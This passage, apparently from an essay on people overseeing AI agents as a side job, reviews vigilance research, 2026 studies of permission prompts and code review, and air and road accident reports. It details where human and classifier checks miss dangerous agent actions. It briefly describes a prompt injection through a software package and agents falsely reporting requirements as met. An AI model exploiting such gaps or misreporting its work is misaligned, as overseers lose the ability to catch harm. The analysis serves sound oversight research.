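An overseer who reads every request but hesitates to object may need better incentives, while one whose attention drifts needs shorter periods of checking.

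Researchers have had little success in getting people to miss fewer rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that raised the catch rate was giving people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they got feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. AI companies that plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions could copy this method by planting several close together and immediately telling the reviewer which ones she missed. The failure of joint search is a reason not to count on two reviewers to make independent mistakes, since people who work side by side may become less careful at the same time.

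Rewards help to some extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger influence.

Most experiments call a target rare when it appears in 2% to 5% of displays, which is far more often than an overseer is likely to meet a harmful action. A baggage-screening game included rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from the game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which the Association for Psychological Science summarises in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players caught 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 were that rare. Some players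 may not have recognised items they had hardly ever seen. Similarly, a reviewer who has stopped dozens of risky deletions could fail to recognise the first time an agent tries to publish a private report.

### From gauges and suitcases to agents' commands

Participants had ten seconds to respond to a drifting gauge, whereas a permission prompt stays open until it is answered. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a similar distinction between vigilance tasks, where the signal is brief, and medical screening, where the image stays until the expert moves on. The simulator results are most relevant to agents that work in the background without asking permission, because a harmful step can begin and end while the developer is looking at her code. When an agent does ask, she can't overlook the request, but she can approve it without reading it properly, and the search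 experiments are a better guide to that mistake.

Both kinds of experiment require little understanding. Anyone who looks at a pointer can see that it is off centre, and a hammer among toys is easy to recognise. An agent's actions can be harder to judge. A command such as `make clean` looks the same whether it deletes build files or test data. Nearly perfect detection by people who only watched gauges therefore does not predict how well dedicated reviewers of agents will do. They will have more time than reviewers with other duties to open the file that defines the command, but they still have to think of opening it and know which data the project needs.

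The main task also differs. Steering involves no language, so multiple-resource theory predicts that it will interfere less than coding does with reading a command. But a developer can pause without her code changing, whereas the simulator's target keeps drifting. She may check an agent much better than the participants checked their gauges if she takes those pauses, or worse if her deadline keeps her typing.

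The participants had no stake in the outcome, and most were new to the job. The experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of a developer's knowledge of her project from the harm of her bias towards it. Any comparison of developers with dedicated reviewers depends heavily on both.

Fleck and Mitroff's participants corrected many of their misses because they could still reverse an answer after giving it. A developer who approves a deletion and realises her mistake a second later usually can't, because the command has already run. If the agent waited a few seconds before carrying out an approved command that can't be undone, she would have the same chance to correct herself. This delay would be easy to add to permission prompts and would help with hasty approvals, but it wouldn't help if she had failed to understand the command's danger.

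## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

Several experiments from 2026 had people check AI agents' commands, code and answers, rather than gauges and suitcases. Faults in this output are harder to recognise than a drifting pointer on a gauge, and people missed many of them even when checking was their only task.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to oversight as a side duty. In its August announcement about auto mode, Anthropic reported a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.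 Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
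|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the classifier also tended to be harder for people. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

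The testers caught one extra command for every 175 dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, people would have to answer about 1.75 million prompts for each extra catch. At five seconds a prompt, that is more than a year of full-time work. The estimate assumes that people would read prompts as they did in the study, but they might read less carefully if they knew that a classifier was also checking.

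People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, which would account for some of the drop. Even if individual testers did get worse, the cause could be tiredness or the trust built up over 50 harmless requests. A break would help a tired overseer more than one who had stopped expecting trouble.

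Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is roughly how often Claude Code's users refuse prompts in real work, their d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. Those values would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and very reluctant to object. But testers who approved most prompts without reading them would produce similar numbers, and the published results don't show which prompts they read.

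The low catch rate also doesn't show that coding distracted the testers, because no comparison group answered the same prompts with nothing else to do. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully, and she knows her project well enough to notice a command that doesn't belong in it. But she may also have approved thousands of harmless prompts over several months, which could make her less careful than someone who started that morning.

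Using clearly dangerous commands probably also favoured the classifier, because recognising them did not require knowing the user's intentions. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much people add when a command is dangerous only given what the user intended.

Anthropic was testing its own product, so someone else should ideally replicate the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In his example, a software package tells the agent to use a second package to download some model files before running the tests, and the second package steals data. He doubted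 that any version of auto mode could stop this. A developer would struggle to stop it too, because the text of the command looks as harmless as `make clean`.

### Fewer prompts and rules set in advance

If long runs of prompts wear people down, people might oversee agents better with fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways of reducing the number of prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, had no task other than supervising an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

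People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participants. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so removing almost half of the prompts brought no visible gain. But the participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, which is too little to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help a developer who is on her fiftieth.

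A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. Part of the gap may come from differences between the groups, since Yan first assigned people at random but later recruited only for this group.

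Some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. In the group that saw every prompt, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. How often people block unrequested favours is therefore a poor guide to how often they would stop an agent from deleting a database.

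### Faults in code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished code when they can take their time and run it. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code violated a requirement but still passed the tests. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

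The participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so an employer can't find the missed defects by asking reviewers how sure they are.

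The time people spent on each task was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the defect after finding it. People also rated their own checking as more thorough on tasks where they caught the defect, but these ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves highly weren't necessarily more thorough than others.

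The researchers traced where the checking went wrong. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not.

Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects. They looked into a risk specific to the task in only 40, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 and corrected the code in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. In about half of the tasks, they never had the evidence, usually because they hadn't thought of the right test. These participants weren't doing another job at the same time, so protected time alone wouldn't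 have solved this problem.

Programming skill may help more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Many working developers also seem to rely on tests as these participants did. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct.

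After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second round and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice could explain some of this improvement, so the result is only moderate evidence for giving reviewers regular feedback.

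A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 defects involved only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the effect is real, planting an occasional fault in a developer's prompts would keep her alert only briefly.

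The 39% may be too high for real projects because four of the six tasks contained some kind of fault, which gave people far more reason for suspicion than a normal working day would. It may also be too low, since at least one participant put in less effort because the tasks seemed unimportant. The kind of fault also mattered a great deal, as people fixed 75% of the billing faults but only 8% of the faults in another task.

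### What better displays change

A better display might help reviewers who fail because they don't know where to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) explored this idea in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and lists its steps with explanations and screenshots.

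In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. One was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive. Several had doubts about the agent's method but decided not to investigate.

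The second study tested three kinds of summary of the agent's work. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linking to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. When explaining their mistakes, people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to that process while hiding errors in individual steps.

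In the third study, the researchers combined the most useful features into one display and compared it with the ordinary list of steps. Participants judged four answers with each, two of them wrong. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the list. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display (37 of 48 judgements) and 72.9% with the list (35 of 48).

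The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so that small gain came from good answers. People judged two more of these correctly with the new display, and rejected none. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6, although this estimate is imprecise. A plausible reason is that the new display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent reported as completed, even when the report was wrong.

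A display can avoid this problem by recording the agent's actions directly instead of relying on the agent's reports. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested such a display with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains data the user didn't want sent.

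Each volunteer used one of four displays and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The simplest display briefly described the action. The second added its exact details, and the third added the user's original instruction and a full log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them to state the consequence, for example that an attachment that came from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor.

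| Display | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have added a little. The adjusted gain between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. From the simplest display to the fullest, people became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and more willing to object (the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.2).

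The consequence display took 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, or about 28 minutes over 100 prompts. A developer using this display would reject about 140 of the 990 harmless actions in the earlier example of a working day if she refused them at the same rate as the volunteers. She would probably reject fewer in practice, because people object less when harm is rare, but she would then also catch fewer unsafe actions.

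The display's usefulness also depends on the accuracy of the monitor that supplies its facts. The volunteers always saw correct statements, but in a separate test without people, the monitor detected 89.2% of violations. A reviewer who relied on it would get no warning about the rest. Even with correct statements, the volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, the same number as with the plain log.

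These results differ from those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues partly because the reviewers in the two studies had different information. Hossain's volunteers couldn't detect a forbidden transfer without knowing where the file came from, so telling them helped. The people who judged Magentic-UI already had the full record and a web browser, and many redid the task. Companies should therefore expect oversight to improve more from giving overseers missing information than from reorganizing what they already have.

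### Keeping track of several agents

A good display helps a developer only if she looks at it, which becomes harder when she runs several agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps her divide up the work, records each session and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished or need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two projects of six small tasks, one with the tool and one without.

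With ParallelPilot, participants completed an average of 5.7 of the six tasks, compared with 4.2 without it, and completed 63% more tasks per minute. At the busiest moment, they had about one more agent running at the same time. Their rating of how well they noticed when agents finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale. But they felt hardly more in control and didn't think their interventions were more successful. When the researchers asked which arrangement made it easier to verify the agents' output, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their usual tools.

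ParallelPilot didn't clearly make verification worse either, though the researchers didn't measure how accurately people verified the code or ask for a systematic review. Some participants said they understood the work less well once the tool kept track of it for them. Without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing whenever they switched sessions, which refreshed their memory. One felt she was "not thinking as hard" with the tool.

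Producing more work without checking it better can increase the total harm. If developers deliver 63% more tasks an hour and miss a defect in the same proportion of tasks as before, 63% more defects get through each hour. A company that adopts such a tool would have to spend some of the saved time on review to keep the number of missed defects constant.

Dashboards are more useful for failures that a computer can detect. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. A small window changed colour as the agent made more errors in a row, and the system paused the agent when it seemed stuck. When people returned to the spreadsheet, they got a spoken and visual summary of what the agent had done. People using this system did better on the spreadsheet than people with text updates, and no worse on the arithmetic.

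In the simulator experiments of the 1990s, by contrast, moving the gauges to the centre of the screen didn't help. The gauges were easier to see, but people had no signal that the automation had failed. Sidekick signals a likely failure, so a busy person knows when to look. It detects failures with a second model that compares screenshots from before and after each action, and it can't warn about errors that this model also misses.

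### The missing comparison

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to compare people who oversee an AI agent as a side duty with people who do nothing else. Chang and colleagues came close, since their participants had a separate main task, but they compared different displays and included a comparison with people who worked without an agent. Mitchell and colleagues criticise the double role of user and overseer in a position paper, but they don't measure how much harm the role does.

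It is tempting to compare results across experiments instead.

| Experiment | Separate main task | How common faults were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding | One command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | None | Four of six tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | None | Half of requests | 45% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | None | Half of answers | 54% |
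| Yan, approval of every action | None | Seven of 18 actions | 60% |

The only group with a separate main task did by far the worst, as expected if divided attention makes people worse at checking. But faults were also rarest in this group, and only its members didn't know that researchers were testing how well they checked. In the baggage-search experiments, rarity alone raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, so the gap between 13.6% and 45% could arise even if coding had no effect. What counted as a fault also differed between groups, ranging from a dangerous command to an unrequested phone call.

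There is some direct evidence that working with AI leaves people with less attention to spare. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who were trying to understand code also had to respond to a vibration. With AI help, they responded about 11% more slowly and caught 93% of the vibrations instead of 97%. A developer who uses one AI tool for her main work may therefore be a little slower to notice an alert about another, though noticing a vibration is much easier than judging a command.

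Researchers could fill the gap by adding a group to Anthropic's experiment. Half of the testers would write code and answer prompts, while the other half would only answer prompts. Both groups would get the same requests, single dangerous command and vague explanation of the study. With about 200 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 25%. They would also need to record which harmless prompts people refused and how long they kept each prompt open.

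The researchers could also have some testers write the agent's instructions, and add commands to the test that are harmful only because they contradict those instructions. This would measure how much a developer gains from knowing what she asked for. Testers who wrote the instructions might catch more harmful commands than undistracted reviewers who could only read the instructions.

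## Accident investigations where one person covered two posts

An air traffic control tower can let one controller cover two posts when traffic is light. On the evening of January 29, 2025, a controller at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport was handling both the airplanes landing and taking off and the helicopters passing through. At 8:48 pm, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines flight from Wichita collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died.

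The controller was a dual-role operator, a control-room worker who fills two defined posts at once. Both of his posts involved keeping aircraft apart, whereas a developer who approves an agent's commands between edits also has code to deliver. His case is therefore evidence about divided attention and lack of time, but it provides little evidence about incentives.

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the controller's work almost second by second.

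### The last two minutes

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet to the south was circling to land on runway 33. The jet's path would cross the east bank of the river, which the helicopter was following. Static on the helicopter's radio hid the word "circling". Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that the crew had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant keeping clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed.

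The controller didn't check that the helicopter crew were looking at the right airplane. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, concluded that he was wrong to expect them to have the jet in sight. An Army instructor told the NTSB that he had sometimes asked for visual separation 15 to 20 seconds before he saw the traffic, because otherwise the tower might make him wait. But trusting pilots had almost always worked, and a former manager said that the tower relied on it "99% of the time". The controller based his approval on a report from the crew he was supervising, much as the green ticks in the Magentic-UI experiment were based on the agent's own reports.

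Over the next two minutes, he and the pilots exchanged 29 radio transmissions, about one every four seconds. He lined up an airplane for departure, told an Air Force helicopter to wait, directed an airplane that had just landed, and cleared the departing one for immediate takeoff. He then approved routes for the Air Force helicopter and for a medical helicopter about 16 miles to the west. With 90 seconds left, he was responsible for 12 aircraft. He had meant to go back and tell the jet's crew about the helicopter but never did, partly because he believed the jet would land before the helicopter reached its path.

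The tower's conflict alert came on 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key as he spoke, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The crew again reported an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and he again agreed. Another airplane then called him for the third time, and he was talking to its crew when the helicopter and the jet collided.

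NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy presented the agency's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. She explained that asking a question took the controller less mental effort than issuing a proper safety alert, which would have required him to work out where the aircraft were relative to each other and tell the pilots what to do. Such an alert to either crew could have given them time to avoid the collision.

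### What a second controller might have changed

With separate posts, one controller would have had seven airplanes and another five helicopters. The NTSB concluded that the posts should have been separate, given the traffic, and that covering both had harmed the controller's performance. It was more cautious about the outcome, and in the analysis that Homendy presented, the helicopter crew "might have received" a more timely and effective warning if the posts had been separate.

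That caution is justified, because in the last two minutes a helicopter controller would still have had to answer the Air Force and medical helicopters, though not the airplanes. The two aircraft in conflict would also have been under different controllers, so the one who sent the jet to runway 33 would have had to tell the helicopter controller, or the helicopter controller would have had to notice it himself. Some controllers told the NTSB that they preferred combined posts because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague and could build a fuller picture of the traffic. Others valued having a second controller watching and a quieter radio when the posts were separate.

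Even so, a separate helicopter controller would probably have helped. That controller's main duties included keeping helicopters away from arriving and departing airplanes, and a controller handling five aircraft has more time for this than one handling 12. A company that appoints a dedicated reviewer for its AI agents faces a similar trade-off between attention and context.

A staff shortage did not force the tower to combine the posts. Three qualified controllers and a trainee were on break, and the supervisor said he had enough staff to separate the posts if needed.

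The controller's workload was only one of several causes. The statement of probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists failures by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review it regularly and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. It also lists the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be. The helicopter was at about 278 feet on a route with a 200-foot limit. A newer collision-avoidance system could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair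 Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

A safer route would have protected both crews even when the controller was overloaded, whereas a second controller would only have improved their chances on a route that left very little room for error.

### Backups that got busier at the same time

The controller had an assistant, who was supposed to watch the traffic and warn him of conflicts. When he covered both posts, she also had to monitor the helicopter and airplane radio frequencies. Shortly before the collision, she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. Homendy said the NTSB concluded that she should have watched the aircraft and left the notes until traffic was lighter.

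Her regular job was managing traffic flow, and she was working as an assistant that evening to stay certified for the post. In the month before, she had spent about an hour and a half as an assistant and no time at the helicopter post. The NTSB nevertheless found her qualified and current, and did not attribute her choice to lack of practice.

Combining the posts gave the controller more work and distracted the person meant to catch his mistakes. A second overseer adds less protection when the same burst of activity overloads both people.

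The supervisor was responsible for deciding when to separate the posts. He had been working for more than four hours, the last two as supervisor. Under their union agreement, controllers shouldn't work more than two hours without a break, but this rule doesn't cover supervisors. He told the NTSB that the tower had been handling "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the collision, but the records show three to five at each point investigators counted in the last 20 minutes. He also didn't recall the conflict alert.

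The NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert because of his long time on duty and his complacency. On time on duty, Homendy cited a simulated control-room study in which people took longer to notice complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes, which is a vigilance decrement. His failure to see the collision coming doesn't prove complacency. His wrong helicopter count is better evidence, although he gave the count after witnessing the crash and may have misremembered.

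The controller could also have asked for help himself, but the tower's procedures and training materials gave no guidance on how or when to ask for relief.

The conflict alert was also a weak safeguard. Wilson noted that such alerts were common at this airport and were presented the same way regardless of how serious the conflict was, so controllers might have become desensitised to them. Hospital staff and security analysts call this alert fatigue. But the controller spoke to the helicopter crew within about six seconds of the alert, so there is little sign that he ignored it. If he was desensitised, he may have treated a real emergency as a reason to double-check.

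### When to separate the posts again

The tower's rules called for a separate helicopter controller from 10 am to 9:30 pm on weekdays, but supervisors could combine the posts after considering the traffic, weather and staffing. The collision happened on a Wednesday evening, within those hours. The posts had been separate for only about 80 minutes that day, and one person had been covering both since 3:40 pm. The supervisor on duty had not made the decision to combine them but considered the arrangement standard, so an exception for quiet periods had apparently become normal practice.

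It had also become harder to track how often supervisors combined the posts, because in 2023 the tower stopped requiring them to record in the daily log when they did so. In 2024, it stopped requiring them to record why.

The traffic rose and fell during the controller's last 20 minutes, as counts from the NTSB show.

| Time before the collision | Airplanes | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
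| 20 minutes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3½ minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 90 seconds | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Around the time of the first peak, the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" and considered asking to have the posts separated. He later said that he would have asked if he had received two more helicopters, but one left instead. When traffic peaked again, he had the same number of helicopters as before and two more airplanes. If he was waiting for a total of seven helicopters, he would not have asked then either, even though he had more aircraft than at any other count.

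By then it would have been too late to ask a colleague on break to take over the helicopters. The colleague would have had 90 seconds to get to the control room, learn where all five were and take them over, and the handover would have distracted the controller when he had the least attention to spare. A supervisor therefore has to separate posts when he expects traffic to build up, and should combine them again only after it has been quiet for a while. The NTSB recommended a risk-assessment tool to help supervisors decide this, and limits on how long supervisors work without relief.

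The same applies if one person reviews alerts about two teams' AI agents overnight. Her employer should call in a colleague well before she reaches the limit of what she can handle, because the colleague needs time to understand the open cases.

### One controller at two workstations

In the Washington tower, the supervisor could have told from a count of aircraft that one person had too much to do. The number of aircraft would have been a much weaker warning in Zurich on the night of July 1, 2002, when a Russian airliner and a cargo jet guided by the Zurich control centre collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, examined the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

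Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest in a lounge, too far away to hear a call. Management had tolerated this practice for years. The other controller was handling the centre's whole airspace from one workstation when an Airbus bound for nearby Friedrichshafen airport arrived unexpectedly late. He guided it from a second workstation, which had a different radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale, and he had to move between the two to talk to the crews.

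Technicians working on the centre's systems had switched off the main telephone lines, and their work had also disabled the visual conflict alert. The controller spent longer than he intended trying to phone Friedrichshafen while the airliner and the cargo jet approached each other at the same altitude. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried 11 times to call Zurich, without success. An audible alert sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

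When the controller noticed the conflict, he told the Russian crew to descend. Their on-board collision-avoidance system then issued a command to climb, but they kept descending. The cargo jet's crew were also descending, following their own system's command. The BFU named the controller's late detection and the Russian crew's descent as the immediate causes. It also blamed incomplete and contradictory international rules for collision-avoidance systems and management's failure to keep the workstations staffed.

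If the Zurich controller had seen the conflict earlier, he could have prevented the accident with one simple instruction. The BFU considered it understandable that he didn't call his colleague back, because he thought he could handle the traffic he knew about. Any arrangement that relies on overseers to ask for relief has this weakness, since the person who most needs help may not know what she is missing. Management had also sent a coordinator to work with the technicians. The coordinator stayed near the workstation all evening and could have given some help, but the controller took him for another technician.

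In May 2001, a year before the accident, the same controller was working alone when two aircraft came too close together, and Swiss investigators partly blamed the lack of a second controller. The company added a scale bar to its radar screens to help controllers judge distances, but it still let controllers work alone at night. The scale bar wasn't available on the night of the accident.

### An assigned task and a personal phone in Tempe

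Uber also combined two jobs in its self-driving test cars. One operator used to sit behind the wheel and watch the road while another sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, after fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber gave both tasks to the person behind the wheel, which allowed it to run more cars. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

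*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reports that the tablet recorded no entries just before the crash, although the operator told investigators she had been busy with it. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone. She was looking down again from about six seconds until one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash.

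The crash is therefore some evidence of what Uber lost by removing the second operator, who might have seen the pedestrian or told the driver to put her phone away, but it is not evidence that taking notes while watching the road overloaded the driver. The NTSB described the second operator as a safeguard and a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. It named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the software was driving.

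The operator had little to do except watch the car, so she was more like a dedicated reviewer than like a developer with a deadline. She had already driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Her case supports the laboratory finding that people with little else to do can be poor monitors, though unlike those participants, she chose to watch a show. An employer who assigns someone only oversight work still has to check whether that person is doing it.

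A camera in each car faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber's checks identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. Operators worked in pairs for the first part of that period and alone for the rest, so we can't tell from the total whether they used their phones more once they were alone. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It made these changes together, along with many others, so it would be hard to attribute any later improvement to the second person.

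### Why accidents reveal mechanisms but not rates

Accident investigators can show how a failure unfolded in far more detail than most experimenters can. Radio recordings show that the Washington controller answered the alert within seconds but still gave an inadequate warning, and Uber's data contradict the operator's account. Designers of oversight for AI agents should take these failures seriously because they happened to trained people with lives at stake.

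Investigators also know which two of the 12 aircraft mattered, so an assistant who was writing notes about the others looks careless. Without a collision, the same notes might have seemed conscientious. Hindsight is less likely to have biased the conclusion that the posts should have been separate, because the tower's own rules, written months earlier, called for separate posts at that hour.

These three cases don't show how much more often accidents happen when one person covers two posts. They leave out shifts when one controller worked both posts and everyone landed safely, because nobody investigates those. They also leave out accidents in fully staffed control rooms. If a tower combined its posts for nine hours in every ten, about nine in ten of its accidents would happen with combined posts even if combining them made no difference.

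The Tempe crash is also weak evidence that having one operator instead of two raises the risk of a fatal crash, because it is a single case. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If half of those trips had one operator and half had two, and the second operator made no difference, the only fatal crash would still have had a 50% chance of happening on a one-operator trip.

Researchers would need to know how many hours controllers spent in each arrangement, and how many dangerous conflicts occurred in each, to estimate the added risk. They would also have to compare hours with similar traffic, because supervisors tend to combine posts when it is quiet, which could make combined posts look safer than separate ones. The NTSB has recommended that supervisors in all towers log when and why they combine another post with local control, which would supply part of the missing information.

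Close calls are more common than collisions but can be just as hard to count. Investigators found 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the Washington airport from 1988 to 2024 in a database of voluntary reports. Inspectors can observe some ordinary shifts, as nuclear regulators do with reactor advisers who hold a second post. AI companies are in a better position than either investigators or inspectors because they can record who was responsible for each agent, what else that person was working on and how many requests arrived at the time. They could also plant faults and compare the share caught in busy and quiet hours, without waiting for an accident.

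## Inspections of oversight roles combined with other jobs

Inspectors can see how a site organises oversight when nothing has happened, while accident investigators mostly study shifts that went wrong. US government inspectors have twice examined a safety role that many people held on top of another job. One was the engineer who advised a nuclear control room crew in an emergency, and the other was the embassy security officer who was supposed to read computer logs. The engineer's other job was also about running the reactor safely, so his main problems were attention and independence. The security officer is more like a developer who oversees AI agents, because her managers judged her mainly on other work.

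### A newcomer's view of the reactor

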